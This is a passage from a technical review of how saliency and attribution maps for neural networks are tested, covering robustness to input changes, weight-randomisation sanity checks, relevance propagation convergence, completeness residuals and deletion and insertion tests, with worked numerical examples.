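where $D$ measures the difference between the two maps. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had been most important. Others moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible or pushed importance into a region chosen beforehand. Each attack took 300 small steps.

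They used average images as the references for IG and DeepLIFT, so the references stayed the same when the picture changed. They tested 512 randomly sampled photographs that the network had classified correctly. Their attacks produced very different maps from the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT without changing the label. As a control, they also added random noise of the same maximum size as the attacks. This control matters because random noise can look as damaging as an attack under the usual measures, as Kamath and colleagues later found.

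An attack finds the worst case, which may be rare among the small changes that a camera or a scanner causes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, also looked for the worst case, but they measured the change in the map relative to the change in the input:

$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2}{\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_2}.$$

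The maximum runs over all inputs within a distance $\rho$ of $x$. LIME and similar methods have no usable gradient, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested search algorithms that need only the explanation method's output. They estimated the ratio at 100 test points on several public datasets and concluded that most current methods weren't robust. They compared methods with each other rather than setting a universal acceptable value.

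Later researchers proved guarantees for smoothed maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that the ratio for SmoothGrad can't exceed the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so more noise gives a stronger guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) instead proves a minimum top-k overlap. For example, if a small change to the image can't lift any pixel ranked 120th or lower above any of the first 80, at least 80 of the top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. This is because any pixel from rank 120 or lower that gets in must still rank behind all of the first 80, and if none gets in, only the 19 pixels ranked 101st to 119th can replace pixels in the top 100.

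### When a map ought to change

A smaller ratio isn't always better. In the loan model, the slope for income is 2 + 0.5 × years, so each extra year in the job raises it by 0.5. The gradient map's worst-case ratio is 0.5 everywhere. A method that always returned the same slopes would have a ratio of 0, but it would not show that income counts for more the longer an applicant has been in the job.

The change can also be sudden. Suppose a model returns the larger of two features. It returns 1.01 for both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but that value comes from the first feature in one case and the second in the other. With an all-zero baseline, the IG maps are (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01), and their cosine similarity is 0. This complete difference correctly reflects the model's switch between features, even though the inputs are almost the same.

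Many image networks contain thousands of such switches. ReLU units output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it, so a network that uses them is exactly linear across any region of inputs where the same units stay active. The gradient is constant within each region and can jump at its edge. Ghorbani and colleagues give a similar explanation for why maps are fragile. Their attack shows that the map can change a lot, but it doesn't establish whether the method or the network caused the change.

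Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that older tests mix up these two causes. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half of the altered images, so inputs that look alike to a person can be quite different to the network. They propose comparing only inputs that the model itself treats as similar. An altered image $\tilde x$ qualifies if

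$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2\le\rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class. The robustness measure is the average L2 distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images. To produce them, Kiourti and colleagues train a small image generator for each test picture on about 1,500 copies of it. (The training formula they print penalises score differences below $\delta$ instead of above it, which contradicts the definition, though they report that the generated images stayed within the limit.)

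Controlling the output removes one legitimate reason for a map to change. By completeness, two IG maps with a fixed reference have totals that differ by exactly the difference in output, which forces their L2 distance to be at least

$$\frac{|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Kiourti and colleagues show results for $\delta=5$, which is a loose limit. On a 784-pixel digit, a score difference of 5 means an L2 distance of at least 0.18. It also changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other classes' scores stay the same.

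Even a limit of zero wouldn't be enough, since the "larger of two" model gives both inputs the same output. For ReLU networks, counting how many units switch on or off between the two inputs would be a more direct check. The plain gradient can't change if no units switch, but an accurate method might well produce a different map if many do.

To support their measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained one accurate and one inaccurate network on each of three image datasets and ranked the attribution methods by robustness. Their measure gave the same order for both networks, but an older sensitivity measure didn't. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the older measure ranked IG last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. But the order may be constant simply because their measure uses raw L2 distance, which makes a method with small scores look robust on any network.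 Dividing each map by its L2 norm first would show whether the order still holds.

### Pairs, inputs and averages

Like the pairs of SHAP runs that Hwang and colleagues compared, Afifi's six pairs aren't independent, because each of his four copies takes part in three of them. To see how much this matters, suppose each run $i$ shifts all its scores by an amount $a_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that the score of a pair is $\mu+a_i+a_j$. The mean over all pairs of $R$ runs then has a variance of

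$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{R}.$$

The uncertainty shrinks with the number of runs, $R$, but the number of pairs grows much faster than $R$. Applying the usual standard-error formula to the pair scores therefore gives a variance that is, on average, $R+1$ times too small. The standard error is too small by a factor of 2.2 with four runs and 4.6 with 20 runs. These figures are for the extreme case in which the runs cause all the variation between pairs, but any shared run biases the standard error downward.

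Resampling by input avoids treating the scores as independent:

1. For each input, average the agreement scores over all pairs of runs.
2. Draw as many inputs as the test contains, with replacement, and take the mean of their averages.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the means gives an interval.

All scores from one input stay together. For delivery routes, an "input" should be the whole route, because its decisions are related. Altered copies of one photograph also belong together.

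The interval shows how much the result could vary with new inputs to the same trained models, but not with new training runs. To see how much the mean depends on any one run, the tester can leave out each run in turn and recompute it. With only four runs, it's best to print all four results. Ye and Farnia's comparison of training sets uses one pair of networks, so averaging over more photographs can't show how another pair would score.

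An interval around the mean can also hide a group for whom the maps disagree. Suppose a bank retrains its loan model and compares the old and new maps for 100 applicants, 20 of whom are in their first year at work.

| | 80 established workers | 20 new workers | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Retrained model B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both models have a mean of 0.80. If everyone within a group has the same score, resampling gives an interval of about 0.74 to 0.86 for model A, which doesn't show that a fifth of the applicants get almost unrelated explanations. The median, 0.95, is even more misleading. A histogram would reveal the two groups, as would the 10th percentile, which is 0.20. Krishna and colleagues plotted such distributions for COMPAS and found that, for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some people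 in the test set.

Selecting inputs can raise the mean agreement by excluding the group whose maps agree least. Suppose the bank follows Müller and colleagues and keeps only applicants for whom the old model and model A make the same decision, and that this excludes 15 of the 20 new workers. The mean agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.91, though no map has changed. Testers should therefore report how they selected the inputs, how many they excluded, and the agreement for excluded inputs where maps of the same output can be computed for both models.

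## Testing whether the agreement depends on the trained model

A saliency method that returns the same map for every input and every model has an agreement score of 1 across seeds, references, retrained models and altered pictures, but it explains nothing. A tester could detect this by comparing maps of different photographs, which would also have an agreement of 1. An edge detector is harder to detect this way because it marks the outlines in a picture, so its maps differ between photographs. It never uses the model, however, so any two models get identical maps. In a test across retrained models, it would have a perfect raw score and a low chance level, and would rank above every real method.

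To detect a saliency method that acts as an edge detector, the tester has to change the model so much that the saliency map should change too. If the maps from before and after the change still agree closely, the method fails the test.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that works like this:

1. Compute maps from the trained network.
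2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, and compute new maps for the same inputs.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute the maps again, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, score the agreement between the new maps and the original ones.

They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer. In a separate test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its weights were trained, but there was no real relation between the pictures and labels for it to learn.

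They compared the maps using Spearman correlation on both signed values and absolute values, SSIM, and the Pearson correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). These histograms summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, hardly changed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later found a bug in the original code that had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed, but they confirmed that the maps ignore the last layer.

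On the photo classifier Inception v3, the IG and gradient times input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. The Spearman correlation of absolute scores, SSIM and HOG similarity all stayed high, but the Spearman correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

The earlier digit shows how this can happen. With a black reference, its 627 black pixels (out of 784) score zero whatever the weights are. Suppose the trained and random networks give the other 157 pixels unrelated scores with random signs. If we rank pixels by absolute score, the black pixels are tied at the bottom of both maps, and the Spearman correlation is about 0.98. If we rank by signed score, they are tied in the middle, and the expected correlation is 0.

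A different reference can also eliminate the 0.98 correlation. With a mid-grey reference, every pixel of a purely black-and-white digit is equally far from its reference value, so the absolute scores depend only on the network's slopes. If the two networks' slopes are unrelated, the expected correlation is 0 with or without signs. A report that IG passes or fails this test therefore has to state which reference was used and whether the signs were kept.

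### Passing random relevance backwards

Sixt and colleagues explained why many methods fail. These methods start from a class score and pass it back through the network, and each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed it. The best-known family is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). One common LRP rule counts only positive contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k[w_{jk}h_k]^+}\,R_j .$$

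Here $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative values with zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass is a product of such matrices.

A matrix has rank one if it can be written as $C=c\,\gamma^\top$, a column times a row. For any vector $v$,

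$$Cv=c\,(\gamma^\top v),$$

which is always the same column $c$ multiplied by a number. If the product of the layer matrices has rank one, the later layers can change the scale or sign of the map but not its pattern.

Take a network with two units per layer, where each unit sends three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to the other:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

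To explain the first class, we start with (1, 0), and for the second class with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.88 |
| 3 | (0.563, 0.438) | (0.438, 0.563) | 0.97 |
| 4 | (0.531, 0.469) | (0.469, 0.531) | 0.99 |

As layers are added, the product approaches a matrix with 0.5 in every position, which has rank one. After four layers, the two classes have almost the same map. If we change the upper 0.25 to −0.25, the matrix only rotates and shrinks vectors, so the cosine between the two maps stays at 0 however many layers there are.

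Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for non-negative matrices in general. Let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine between any two columns of the product of the first $n$ matrices, and let $v_i$ be those columns, scaled to length 1. Multiplying by one more matrix gives new columns that are mixtures of the old ones with non-negative weights, say $a_i$ for one new column and $b_j$ for another. For the two new columns that are furthest apart,

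$$s_{n+1}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,v_i^\top v_j}{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)\big(\sum_j b_j\big)}\;\ge\;s_n .$$

The left inequality holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The right one holds because every $v_i^\top v_j$ is at least $s_n$. So the columns never move further apart. The rest of the proof shows that they converge to a single direction if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. The identity matrix doesn't meet this condition, and multiplying by it leaves the columns unchanged. In simulations with matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, the columns were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

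They measure this in a real network by replacing the relevance at a late layer with random Gaussian noise and passing it back by the method's own rule, then doing the same with a second noise vector. They record the cosine between the two results at every layer. A cosine near 1 or −1 means that the method has lost what distinguished the two vectors, since a rank-one matrix can align them in the same or opposite directions.

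The researchers ran this test on 200 images, with five random vectors per image, for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. Nearly all methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The clear exceptions were DeepLIFT and an LRP rule that equals gradient times input in ordinary ReLU networks. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

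The loss is visible in the maps. For one photograph, VGG-16's LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. The researchers also compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

The cosine test keeps the trained weights, so it doesn't require a decision about what a random network's map should look like. It still needs a control, because some networks produce a cosine of 1 or −1 even with the plain gradient. This result is correct when all the information in a network passes through a single unit, since the later layers receive only one number. Running the plain gradient through the same test shows how much of the map's lost dependence on the later layers comes from the network itself.

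The cosine test can also find a fault that randomisation might miss. One LRP variant uses a gradient-like rule for the final dense layers and a converging rule for the convolutional layers. Its VGG-16 maps changed after randomisation, but the cosine test showed that the final layers could only strengthen or weaken whole regions, not highlight different details within them. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter for every use. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease.

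### Can a random network deserve a similar map?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the same map can be correct for two very different networks. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. If a random network responds to the digit at all, correct maps of the random and trained networks will both highlight it. The maps then agree because of the task, and a tester could wrongly blame the saliency method.

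They put this in causal terms. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over the tasks that a picture could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ an untrained network. A picture of a seven could belong to the usual task of naming the digit, but also to a task of deciding whether the bottom half of the digit is missing.

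For the missing-half task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another experiment, the researchers added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had to name. The researchers also placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of classes. The random network's maps highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed these tests.

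I don't think this result vindicates guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in every layer, so their result shows that the maps depend on some of the weights. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps don't depend on the last layer, and both findings can be true. The evidence also consists of example maps rather than similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that a map must depend on the model, but warn that the test may be too weak to separate the methods people use in practice.

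The layer-by-layer order causes a related problem. When only the top of the network is random, the layers below produce the same activations as before. Suppose the last layer adds up two channels with activations of 10 and 1, and we replace its weights with independent Gaussian draws. The first channel still makes the larger contribution in 94% of draws. A correct map of the altered network should therefore still highlight whatever excites the first channel, so some similarity to the original map does not mean the method is flawed.

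Passing the test is also weak evidence by itself that a method is good, and the method with the lowest score after randomisation isn't necessarily the best. A method that returns new random noise on every run has an expected signed correlation of 0 after randomisation, which is the best possible score. Running it twice on the trained network reveals the problem, because those two maps don't agree either.

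*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the backward calculations themselves instead of the maps. It describes a map as the end points of many weighted paths that lead from the output back to the input. If $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ are the path distributions of two networks, their distance is

$$H=\Big(1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the sum runs over all paths $\zeta$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if the networks share no path. For example, if all the relevance reaches the same pixel through hidden unit A in one network and through hidden unit B in the other, the maps are identical and $H$ is 1.

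In the paper's experiments, the distance $H$ rose sharply as soon as the top layer was randomised, then stayed near its level for fully random networks. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the LRP maps kept an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the originals even after full randomisation. A tester can therefore use $H$ to detect that the calculation changed and that the map failed to show it. But people look at the map, and the paper acknowledges that the map still fails to show the change.

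### One method, three measures, two verdicts

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights. They apply existing saliency methods to the pair to get new methods such as SplitLRP and SplitCAM. As a check, they replace the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with Gaussian noise and compare the maps of 566 photographs before and after.

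| Method | HOG similarity | Signed Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| SplitLRP, layer 19 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| IG | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| SplitCAM, layer 12 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |

SplitLRP's maps barely change when layers are randomised, as measured by Spearman correlation and HOG similarity. Measured by SSIM, they change about as much as IG's maps, with scores from 0.45 to 0.56 across the four versions of SplitLRP tested. DeepLIFT, by contrast, has the highest SSIM of all the methods but a low rank correlation, so a tester who used only SSIM would reject it before SplitLRP.

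A change of scale could explain the SplitLRP numbers. LRP scores add up to one of the network's outputs, and randomising the last layers changes that output. Unlike Spearman and HOG similarity, SSIM depends on scale. Multiplying every score in a map by 2.5 would lower its SSIM with the original to about 0.48, if SSIM's constants are negligible. This explanation remains a guess, because Zimmermann and Loho don't say whether they first brought the maps to a common range. If it is right, the SSIM result reflects a change in the total but not in the pattern. Someone who wants to know which parts of the input the network relied on should use the rank correlation and count SplitLRP as a failure.

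Zimmermann and Loho also consider SplitLRP fairly insensitive. They attribute this to exploding gradients in the split network, which make changes in the last layers insignificant. The theorem about non-negative matrices seems to explain it more directly, since SplitLRP passes relevance back only through non-negative weights.

They claim that SplitCAM and a related method, SplitGrad, have substantially lower similarity than all the established methods, particularly in Spearman and SSIM. Their numbers support this for SSIM but not for Spearman, where several established methods score about 0.1 and versions of SplitCAM and SplitGrad range from 0.10 to 0.73.

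The choice of measure affects the result for other models too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the randomisation test on an image classifier called HiT and reports higher similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

### Scoring stability and sensitivity together

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) combines a test in which saliency maps should stay the same with one in which they should change. Daroya et al. doubt that anyone can predict how a map should respond to random weights, so they use versions of the network saved during ordinary training instead.

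Consistency is the average SSIM between the map of a picture and the map of an altered copy, over all cases where the predicted class stays the same. The alterations include changes of brightness, blurring, flipping and rotation. If the picture was flipped or rotated, they reverse this in the map before comparing. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases where the predicted class changes, either because of the alteration or because the map comes from an earlier version of the network. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

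$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}.$$

A constant map that looks the same when flipped or rotated has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. Random noise also has a COSE near 0 if the SSIM between its maps is near 0, because its consistency is then near 0.

A method can reach a COSE of 50% without responding to the prediction at all. Suppose its maps have an average SSIM of $s$ whether or not the predicted class changes. Its consistency is then $s$, its sensitivity is $1-s$, and its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is 50% at $s=0.5$. This makes 50% a more useful point of comparison than 0.

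Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on eight kinds of model and five image datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest overall COSE, 64.7%, followed by BlurIG (a version of IG that starts from a blurred picture) at 63.2% and IG at 61.3%. SmoothGrad scored 57.9%, and the lowest score was 54.6%. COSE is a harmonic mean, which never exceeds the ordinary mean, so Grad-CAM's score implies that the average SSIM is at least 0.29 higher when the prediction stays the same than when it changes. Grad-CAM scored only 44% with ResNet-50 on a dataset of bird species, probably because it highlights broad areas and similar species differ in small details.

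Part of that 0.29 gap could come from the image rather than the model. An alteration strong enough to change the prediction usually changes the picture more, so even an edge detector's maps would change more. Only the comparison with earlier versions of the network rules this out, because the picture stays the same, but COSE averages those cases with the altered pictures. Reporting the two kinds of sensitivity separately would show whether a method responds to the network or just to the image.

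The predicted class is also an imperfect guide to when a map should change. In one example, the network classified an altered picture of a flamingo as an ibis. A network could base both classifications on the bird's beak, and a correct map would then highlight the beak both times. The baseline also affects the score. The IG maps used a black baseline, so brightening a picture moves every pixel further from its baseline and changes the map even if the network's gradients and prediction stay the same.

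### Adding the control to an agreement test

Comparing a trained network's maps with those of a randomised network can give the chance level for agreement between retrained models. For example, the Grad-CAM maps of Ye and Farnia's two separately trained networks had an SSIM of 0.87. If the maps of a trained and a randomised network also had an SSIM of 0.87, the agreement would be no evidence of what the two trained networks had learned, whereas an SSIM of 0.40 would mean that much of the agreement depended on training.

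| Maps to compare | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| The same trained network, explained twice | The ceiling set by the method's own noise |
| Two trained networks, same picture | The agreement under test |
| A trained and a randomised network, same picture | How much agreement remains without training |
| A trained and a randomised network, different pictures | How much of that remains without shared picture content |
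| A trained network's map and an edge detector's output | Whether the map mostly traces outlines |

All the maps should explain the same class and use the same reference. The tester should draw the random weights several times, because some draws may resemble the trained network more than others, and should report both a signed and an unsigned score if the method produces signed values. If the randomised network scores nearly as high as the second trained network, it's worth repeating the test on pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. If the trained network ignores the other object, which the tester can check by removing it, a method that still highlights both objects after training has failed.

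## Testing whether stable maps describe what the model does

Gradient times input gives the loan applicant scores of 20, 10 and −6 on every run, so the map passes a stability test. The scores change when the model's weights change, so it also passes a randomisation test. But the scores add up to 24, while the applicant's output differs from that of an all-zero application by only 14. A map can therefore pass both tests without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing what the output depends on.

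### Checking the sum

For IG, expected gradients and SHAP, completeness provides a cheap first test. If $\hat\phi_i$ are the computed scores and $x'^{(1)},\dots,x'^{(K)}$ the references, the completeness residual is

$$R=\left|\sum_i\hat\phi_i-\Big(f(x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\big(x'^{(k)}\big)\Big)\right|.$$

The completeness error is the gap between the sum of a map's scores and the value they should add up to, which is the model's output for the input minus its average output over the references. That average has to use the same references as the map, because another sample would have a different average output.

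Suppose a program computes the loan applicant's IG map from an all-zero baseline with $n$ evenly spaced points, the last of which is the input.

| Points | Income | Years | Debt | Sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | −6 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 7.5 | −6 | 19 | 5 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 5.5 | −6 | 15 | 1 |
| 100 | 15.05 | 5.05 | −6 | 14.1 | 0.1 |

The signed ranking is the same in every row, so the Spearman correlation between any two of these maps is 1. A tester who added points until the ranking no longer changed would stop immediately, with a residual of 10.

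In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Their models can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. If a model gives 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C", the probability of C can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. They use the width of that interval, here 0.8, as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and use expected gradients to score how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to it.

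As a controlled check, the researchers wrote questions about fictional diseases and computed saliency maps for four of the questions, using different numbers of random draws. The table gives the medians.

| Reference | Rank correlation between runs | Relative difference between runs' scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
| Same question without a key test result | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
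| All-zero embeddings | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.643 |

Achara and colleagues set a limit of 0.01 for the median residual, and all three references exceeded it. One reference had a residual of 0.64, which is very large because the width can't exceed 1, yet its token rankings had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers switched to IG with more points and higher numerical precision, the largest residual for the paired questions fell to about 0.00001.

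Expected gradients satisfies completeness only on average over its random draws, so part of its residual is sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. A residual that stays the same with more draws is more likely to come from a programming or rounding error. With IG and several references, the tester should check each reference separately, because errors of 0.2 and −0.2 cancel in the average. The check also needs signed scores. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the length of each token's vector of scores, and the sum of those lengths has no useful meaning.

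A small residual is weak evidence that a method divides the total correctly among the features. Giving each of the applicant's three features a third of the 14 points would leave a residual of zero, and so would swapping the scores for income and debt.

### An accurate map of the wrong difference

The sum can also be correct for a difference other than the one the researchers wanted to explain. In their second kind of comparison, Achara and colleagues wanted to know how a test result in the question changed the model's uncertainty, so they used the same question without the result as the reference. IG needs inputs of the same size, but the two texts had different lengths, so the researchers aligned matching passages, filled the gaps with padding, and kept the longer question's settings for which positions the model should read.

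They then measured the width for the shorter question twice, once as the model would normally process it and once in its prepared form.

| Question | Change in width due to the test result, both processed normally | Change from the prepared reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 |

The test result removed almost half a point of uncertainty for the first question. The IG scores add up to 0.003 because they correctly account for the difference from the prepared reference, where the effect has disappeared. The tiny residual therefore can't reveal the problem, but running the model on the reference before and after preparation does, and takes only two evaluations. The same check makes sense for any program that crops, resizes or pads its references.

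Four questions are too few to show how often this happens. The training data also contained a shortcut, because the first medical test named in the text always revealed the answer. Achara and colleagues therefore use these examples to check the arithmetic and don't claim that the maps found the right evidence.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests compare the map with the model's behaviour:

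1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Put the replacement value in place of the top feature and record the model's output for the class under study.
3. Replace the top two features, then the top three, and so on until none of the original input is left.
4. Add up the recorded outputs. A lower total counts as better, because it means that the output fell early.

An insertion test restores the highest-scored features first, and a higher total is better. The choice of replacement value can determine the result of either test.

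The loan applicant's integrated gradients map ranks income first when the baseline is all zeros, and years in the job first when the baseline is the average applicant. We can delete features in the order given by each map, using two kinds of replacement values for the deleted features.

| Order of deletion | Outputs with zeros | Total | Outputs with the average applicant's values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
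| Income, years, debt | −6, −6, 0 | −12 | 10, 6, 9 | 25 |
| Years, income, debt | 4, −6, 0 | −2 | 9, 6, 9 | 24 |

Each map outscores the others when deleted pixels are replaced with values from its own baseline. Computing IG maps from a black baseline and then deleting pixels by painting them black therefore favors those maps.

A deletion test also needs a control, because replacing any feature may change the output. On 100 medical exam questions per model, Achara and colleagues set the embedding of the top-ranked token to zero and compared the change in width with the average change for 20 randomly chosen tokens. Zeroing the top token changed the width by 0.038 more in one model and 0.045 more in the other, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The maps therefore do better than chance at picking out a token that affects the width. The random tokens weren't matched for meaning or position,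 so part of the difference could arise because the maps tend to rank, say, medical terms highly.

### Why the replacement value picks the winner

Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even in a linear model,

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b .$$

If the replacement value is zero, deleting feature $i$ lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, and the output stays lower in every later step. When $u_1$ is the first feature deleted, $u_2$ the second and so on, the total is

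$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x\text{ without }u_1,\dots,u_i)=d\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}.$$

The first deletion counts $d$ times and the last only once, so deleting features from the largest $w_ix_i$ to the smallest gives the lowest total. For a linear model, gradient times input, IG with a zero reference, and occlusion, which blanks out one feature at a time, all give these products as their scores.

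Suppose the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each selected feature. The noise averages 0.5, so the expected change in the output is $w_i/2$, whatever $x_i$ is. The best order then depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient returns. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal for this replacement.

But their proof has the wrong sign. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so starting with the largest weight gives the highest total, which is the worst result in a deletion test. Subtracting the noise would make their conclusion correct. If one pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.1, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9, the gradient ranks the first pixel higher, but gradient times input ranks the second higher.

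| What happens to a deleted pixel | Total in the gradient's order | Total in gradient times input's order |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes zero | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Noise is subtracted (expected total) | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Noise is added (expected total) | 5.9 | 4.9 |

The main point still holds after the correction, because the test favours different methods for the same model under two reasonable-looking replacements. Filling a pixel with fresh noise, which discards its old value, gives another result, because the expected drop is then $w_i(x_i-0.5)$, the IG score with a mid-grey reference. In general, a deletion test on a linear model favours the IG map whose reference equals the expected replacement value.

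### Fifteen methods and eleven replacements

Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on ResNet50 with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 photographs. They repeated the tests with 11 replacement schemes, and the ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could choose a scheme to favour a particular method.

The insertion rankings, based on 14,000 explanations, were much more stable. This is not a good reason to prefer insertion, because the stability came from using pictures unfamiliar to the network. The researchers measured unfamiliarity at each step as the distance between the network's internal features for the altered picture and those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar pictures, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones.

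The difference follows from where each test starts. In a deletion test, the output is highest in the early steps, when most of the photograph is still intact. An insertion test starts with every pixel replaced, and the output can rise while most of them still are. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion therefore gives higher scores to methods that quickly make the picture look familiar again, whichever replacement the tester uses. Neither agreement between replacement schemes nor agreement between saliency maps proves faithfulness.

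On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings depended more on the replacement scheme, and deletion was as unreliable as before. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a more stable measure, still produced rankings of 12 methods that varied across 10 replacement schemes.

*AttributionLab*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), uses networks with hand-set weights, so the relevant pixels are known exactly and don't have to be inferred. One network counts the pixels of several known colours and names the most common colour. Its colour detector adds three signals, one each for the correct amount of red, green and blue, and subtracts 2, so it returns 1 only if all three match. The researchers explain that a designed dataset isn't enough, because a network they trained on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge reached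 100% accuracy without using the centre.

Zhang and colleagues also gave their network extra channels that respond to any colour it wasn't designed to handle and disturb the count, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. Deleting a pixel by painting it such a colour changes the output even if the pixel was irrelevant. They conclude that ordinary deletion tests are unreliable under these conditions. A method that fails on a network whose workings are known is demonstrably faulty, but they caution that passing doesn't show the method will be faithful on other networks.

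### A replacement image made for the network

A good replacement should remove the information in a region while keeping the picture similar to those the network was trained on. None of the 11 schemes achieved both. The schemes that removed more information also made the pictures less like the training pictures. Even when a scheme replaced every pixel, the network confidently assigned a class to most of the resulting pictures.

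Filling the deleted region with a generative model can restore the evidence that the tester wanted to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the region with more snow. A map that correctly highlights the snow would then appear to have failed.

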